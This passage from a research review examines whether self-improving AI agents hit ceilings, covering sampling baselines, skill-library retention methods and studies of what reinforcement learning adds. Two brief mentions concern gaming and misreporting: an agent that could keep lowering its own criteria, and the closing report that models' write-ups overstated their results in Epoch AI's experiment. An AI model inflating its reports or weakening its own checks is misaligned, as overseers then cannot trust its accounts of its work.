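Sampling in batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs, but its added complexity gave no clear advantage. Knowledge in the prompt mattered more in at least one case. When the prompt for circle packing included a function that computes the largest possible circles for given centres, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best result.

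The sphere problem is an exception to the general pattern. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the others found arrangements of 438 or fewer. AlphaEvolve had a different budget and different instructions, so it is unclear from this comparison whether better search explains the gap. But the result shows that $20 of sampling doesn't find everything a language model can help to find.

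Gideoni and colleagues then tested systems that design scaffolds, meaning fixed sequences of model calls for answering a question. Each system searched for a scaffold that would help GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, solve problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The researchers tested the best scaffolds on the 2025 problems. They compared these with a scaffold that needs no search, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. The table gives accuracy in percent over ten repetitions.

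| Scaffold | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of 5 answers | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Most common of 10 answers | 37.0 | 28.7 |
| ADAS, an automatic design system | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Best of 50 independent designs | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| The same, with promising designs retested | 30.7 | 29.0 |

No automatic method clearly beat a vote among ten answers. During the search, the best of the independent designs appeared to score 35.6% on the 2024 problems, but this fell to 26.7% when the researchers repeated the test more times, because the search had mostly picked a lucky design. Retesting the promising designs before choosing one raised the result to the level of the vote, so poor selection was part of the problem. The model was small, so it is hard to say how a current model would do.

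### What a fixed model could compute

In theory, a fixed model may have no ceiling. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't carry out some computations on large inputs by itself. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this limit without changing the model's weights.

Schuurmans had Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B model imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and a table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, and Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state. In state A, for example, the machine writes back the symbol it read and moves right, then goes to state B if the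 symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. A small program puts the current symbol into the prompt, sends it to the model and saves the answer in the memory. There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so one can check that the model handles every case correctly.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that existing models don't need the external memory. It also criticises the earlier construction for relying on outside programs to pass text between the model and the memory.

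The argument is sound, but it is little help in predicting where an agent will stall. In Schuurmans's construction, the model only looks up entries in a small table. Someone still has to supply the program on the tape, and all the difficulty of a real problem lies in supplying it. A coding agent that can run programs already has a universal computer, but it may lack a way to find the right program with a practical amount of compute. There are roughly 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, which is far too many to try blindly.

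A language model makes the search feasible by guessing well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, which is about three when p is 30% and a million when p is one in a million. Growth and search therefore differ mainly in degree as explanations of a rising score. A skill that raises p from 30% to 60% saves an attempt or two. A skill that raises p from one in a million to one in ten makes the task possible in practice, even if the model could already solve it in theory.

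Saving partial solutions can have an effect that large. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would need about ten billion attempts (1/0.1^10) to get all ten right at once. If a verifier can confirm each step and the agent saves each correct step before moving on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

This is the best argument for expecting a skill library to outperform sampling, and it requires no change to the model. It applies only if the task divides into steps that the agent can check separately. That may partly explain why adapting the harness helped in the games, which give feedback along the way, but not on Terminal-Bench, where an attempt either passes or fails.

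### Bounded and open-ended improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a different distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. In the first, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, while in the second it also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, "with no fixed external anchor". An agent that adds skills to pass a benchmark is bounded. So is an agent that rewrites its own code if people chose the benchmark used to judge which versions are better.

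Nearly all the papers in the survey study bounded systems. One person classified them, and companies don't publish all their work, so the balance in practice could be different. Chen and colleagues also find that systems improve most where the evaluator is most reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's assessment of its own work is the least. The Terminal-Bench results fit this well, since every method did better with tests than without them.

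"Bounded" is slightly misleading, because a fixed evaluator doesn't force a system to level off, although Chen and colleagues describe such systems as convergent. A benchmark with 89 tasks has a maximum score, but a proof checker can keep accepting new theorems forever. An agent that rewrites its own criteria could keep lowering them and learn nothing. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is open-ended if an observer keeps meeting new things to learn, so a theorem prover could qualify and an agent that keeps lowering its criteria would not.

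A recent proof gives an idea of how far a system with a fixed checker can get. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and the system later improved the result twice.

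However, the proof is not evidence that the system accumulated skills. PSI's announcement doesn't explain how the system worked or how many attempts it made. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared with the model. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem with the same amount of compute, using only repeated sampling and Lean.

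## Retraining or replacing the model

The evidence so far comes from agents whose model f, in the pair (f, H_t), stayed fixed. Developers can change f by training it on the agent's attempts or by swapping in a stronger model. Training changes the model gradually, usually on the tasks the skill library was built for, so some skills lose their value as the model learns to do without them. After a swap, which happens all at once, the new model may not need some skills and may be unable to follow others, and the agent's records of which skills help all come from the old model.

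### Training a model alongside its library

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. A common variant, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and scores attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, none stands out, and the model learns nothing from the task.

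*Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIM, which combines GRPO with skill management. Every ten training steps, SLIM tests up to four of the most-used skills by running development tasks with and without each one. It keeps a skill if results are clearly worse without it and retires it if the difference stays negligible over several checks. Where the agent keeps failing, OpenAI's o3 writes a new skill based on the failures.

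Shen and colleagues used SLIM to train the small model Qwen3-4B on a text-based household game. The skill library started with 38 skills, grew to 46 and then shrank to 21. With those 21 skills, SLIM solved 87.5% of the test tasks. SkillRL, a rival method that keeps adding skills, ended with 73 and solved 75.0%. Skill0, which gradually withdraws every skill, solved 74.2%. The table compares the model before and after SLIM's training.

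| Model | No skills | SLIM's final 21 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4% | 65.8% |
| After training | 72.7% | 87.5% |

The skills removed 42% of the model's failures before training and 54% after, so they were at least as useful as before on the tasks the model still failed without them. They added fewer points after training (14.8, down from 24.4), but the trained model also had fewer failures left to fix, so the smaller gain does not by itself show that the model had absorbed part of the library.

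The untrained model scored 63.3% with the original 38 skills, only 2.5 points less than with the final 21, so most of the library's value was already present at the start. When SLIM started with no skills, it built a library of 18 and reached 76.4%. That result is probably a better guide to how useful a library built from scratch can be.

Retiring skills seems to matter while the model is changing. A version of SLIM that never retired skills scored 73.4%, and one that made its decisions at random scored 68.8%. The quality of the skill writer mattered much less. SLIM scored 86.7% when an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, rather than o3, wrote the skills.

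The number of skills worth keeping depended on the model and the task. In three runs per model on the household game, Qwen3-4B ended with 19 to 21 skills and the larger Qwen3-8B with 14 or 15. On questions that require a search tool, Qwen3-4B ended with four skills and scored 41.0% with or without them.

### Telling when a model has absorbed a skill

SLIM's test needs extra runs and doesn't show why a skill has stopped helping. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, which uses the attempts that GRPO already makes. For each attempt, TrackRL randomly shows or withholds each retrieved skill. The difference in success rate between attempts with and without a skill measures the skill's usefulness, and the success rate without it measures the model's mastery. TrackRL retires a skill as absorbed only if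 the skill has stopped helping and the model reliably succeeds without it.

One skill left the library at step 39, when the model's mastery of it had reached 0.97 and its usefulness was zero. Such cases were rare, and most skills that left did so because the library was full and they had shown no benefit.

On household tasks of a familiar kind, the model trained with TrackRL solved 78.1% with its skill library and 72.7% without it, compared with 58.6% after ordinary GRPO. When the system never removed skills, the model solved 71.9% with the library and 53.1% without it. The drop was much larger without the library, perhaps because the model came to rely on the skills.

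*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for public skill libraries that serve many models. If an agent does equally well with and without a skill, the model may have absorbed the skill, or the skill may never have worked. Wang, Yao and colleagues wrote a test task for each of more than a thousand skills. In the main set, 82 tasks had perfect scores both with and without the skill, and 18 had zero in both cases. A rule based only on the difference between the two scores treats all 100 skills alike. A published rule that retires skills with a difference below 10 points removed 57.5% of the skills for which the model did badly either way.

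One recommendation is to retire a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it and the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. The second condition is there because a model may score well without the skill when the task is too easy to need it. Nearly half of the tasks with high unaided scores failed this second check.

The practical harm seems smaller than these figures suggest, since deleting a skill that never worked does no immediate damage. When Wang and colleagues applied the deletions on SkillsBench, neither rule detectably lowered performance, while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. The main risk of the simpler rule is that maintainers will record an ability as learned when the model lacks it, and nobody will repair the skill.

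### What a new model does to the library

The same study shows why an agent's skills need rechecking when its model changes. Across four models, 37% of the skills were ready to retire for at least one model but not for another. Between any two models, 14% to 23% of the retirement decisions differed, compared with 5% to 9% when the team resampled a single model's runs. Of the skills retired for one model, roughly a fifth to a third still worked for another. An agent that permanently deletes the skills its model has absorbed may therefore lack skills it needs after a swap, even if the new model is better overall.

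Stronger models haven't made good libraries redundant so far. On SkillsBench, human-written skills helped the newer models about as much as the older ones.

Whether training a model or replacing it helps more depends on the task, as TrackRL's comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna shows. With no training on the tasks and no skills, Luna solved 83.9% of the standard tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The best version of Qwen3-4B, which imitated example solutions and then trained with TrackRL, solved 34.5%. In the household game, Luna solved 50.0% of the familiar tasks, while the trained small model solved 98.4% with its library. Training can make a small model excellent in a narrow environment, but coding across many apps seems to need abilities that this amount of training didn't supply.

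### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, retraining would postpone a plateau without raising the ceiling much. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view of training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

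Suppose, for example, that a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that works on A. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can only solve A.

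Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-mathematics questions that the original model had answered correctly, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions.

Two smaller tests had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 questions that a small model answered correctly only after training, and the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

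One reply is that the training was too short or started too late. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early on and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Both sides could be right about different stages of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a model still in pretraining. When the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability. The original model might still have caught up if given more than 32 attempts.

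*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from, allowing eight attempts per problem. Much of the improvement came from finishing an answer within the length limit. Where the original models already finished within the limit, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and confirmed only five (3.5%) as newly solvable.

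The 20 models include ProRL v2, from a line of work that reports new abilities after prolonged training. At its training limit, its whole gain in physics came from finishing in time. Across the models, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to the number of newly solved problems. This is good evidence that current methods don't greatly expand the range of mathematics and physics problems a model can solve, though all 20 started from models that had already learned to reason at length.

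### Agents may be different

Agents take many steps and see the results, so training has more to improve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which require finding the director first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

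Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in a broader test. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, at a quarter of the usual turn limit and at the full limit.

| Task | Quarter limit, original | Quarter limit, trained | Full limit, original | Full limit, trained |
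|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training helped only when the agent had enough turns. To find out why, the team compared the next actions the two models chose when given identical situations from the grid puzzle and the programming tasks. The trained model chose the better action less than half the time in ordinary situations but about two thirds of the time just after a mistake. It had become better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns.

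An agent that gets better at fixing its errors can start completing long tasks without the model learning any new kind of step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each goes wrong 10% of the time, and any error the agent doesn't fix ruins the attempt. If the agent fixes 20% of its errors, it completes 0.92^100 of its attempts, or about one in 4,200. If it fixes 70%, it completes 0.97^100, or about one in 21. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 1.5% to 96%. On a long enough task, counting solved tasks therefore can't distinguish greater reliability from a new ability.

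The reliance on extra turns is also avoidable. When the team randomly varied the turn limit during training, scores at a quarter of the full limit were 6 to 9 points higher than after ordinary training, and scores at the full limit did not drop.

A single valid success shows that a solution was within the original model's reach, but pass@k can't show that a solution was out of reach. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so some of the "new" problems in these studies may be ones that the original model could already solve but missed by chance. A user who can't check the answers can't pick out the one success among 64, so the original model's lead at high k is often of little practical use. Rare successes still matter for an agent that keeps training on its own attempts, because GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes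 finds.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, avoids this restriction. Yue and colleagues found that it can expand the range of problems a model solves. The new ability comes from the stronger model, so agents that all run on the same model can't supply it to one another through distillation.

### Forgetting

Training, like a growing library, can make an agent worse at tasks it used to solve. Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of their search agent to imitate 200 expert solutions, using the same questions as for reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each of the 100 two-step questions, this copy solved 73, four fewer than the original, having gained three and lost seven. Chance may explain some of those seven losses, but it is less likely to explain the difference from reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine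 questions that the imitating copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

If a bad skill caused the loss, someone can delete it without changing the others. A model's weights don't store each lesson separately, so when retraining caused the loss, the simplest remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the model, which also discards whatever it has learned since. A skill library can offer some protection against forgetting. If a model trained with TrackRL forgets an ability whose skill has been retired, new failures can prompt the system to write the skill again.

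### Can agents invent better training?

An agent could raise its own ceiling if it found a better way to train its model. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

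This is one task, and agents do better when experiments are short and success is easy to measure, as when Anthropic's automated researchers worked on known alignment failures. A general improvement in training takes longer to test and is easier to misjudge. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' write-ups overstated their results, so an agent that chose its next training method from its own reports could adopt one that doesn't work.
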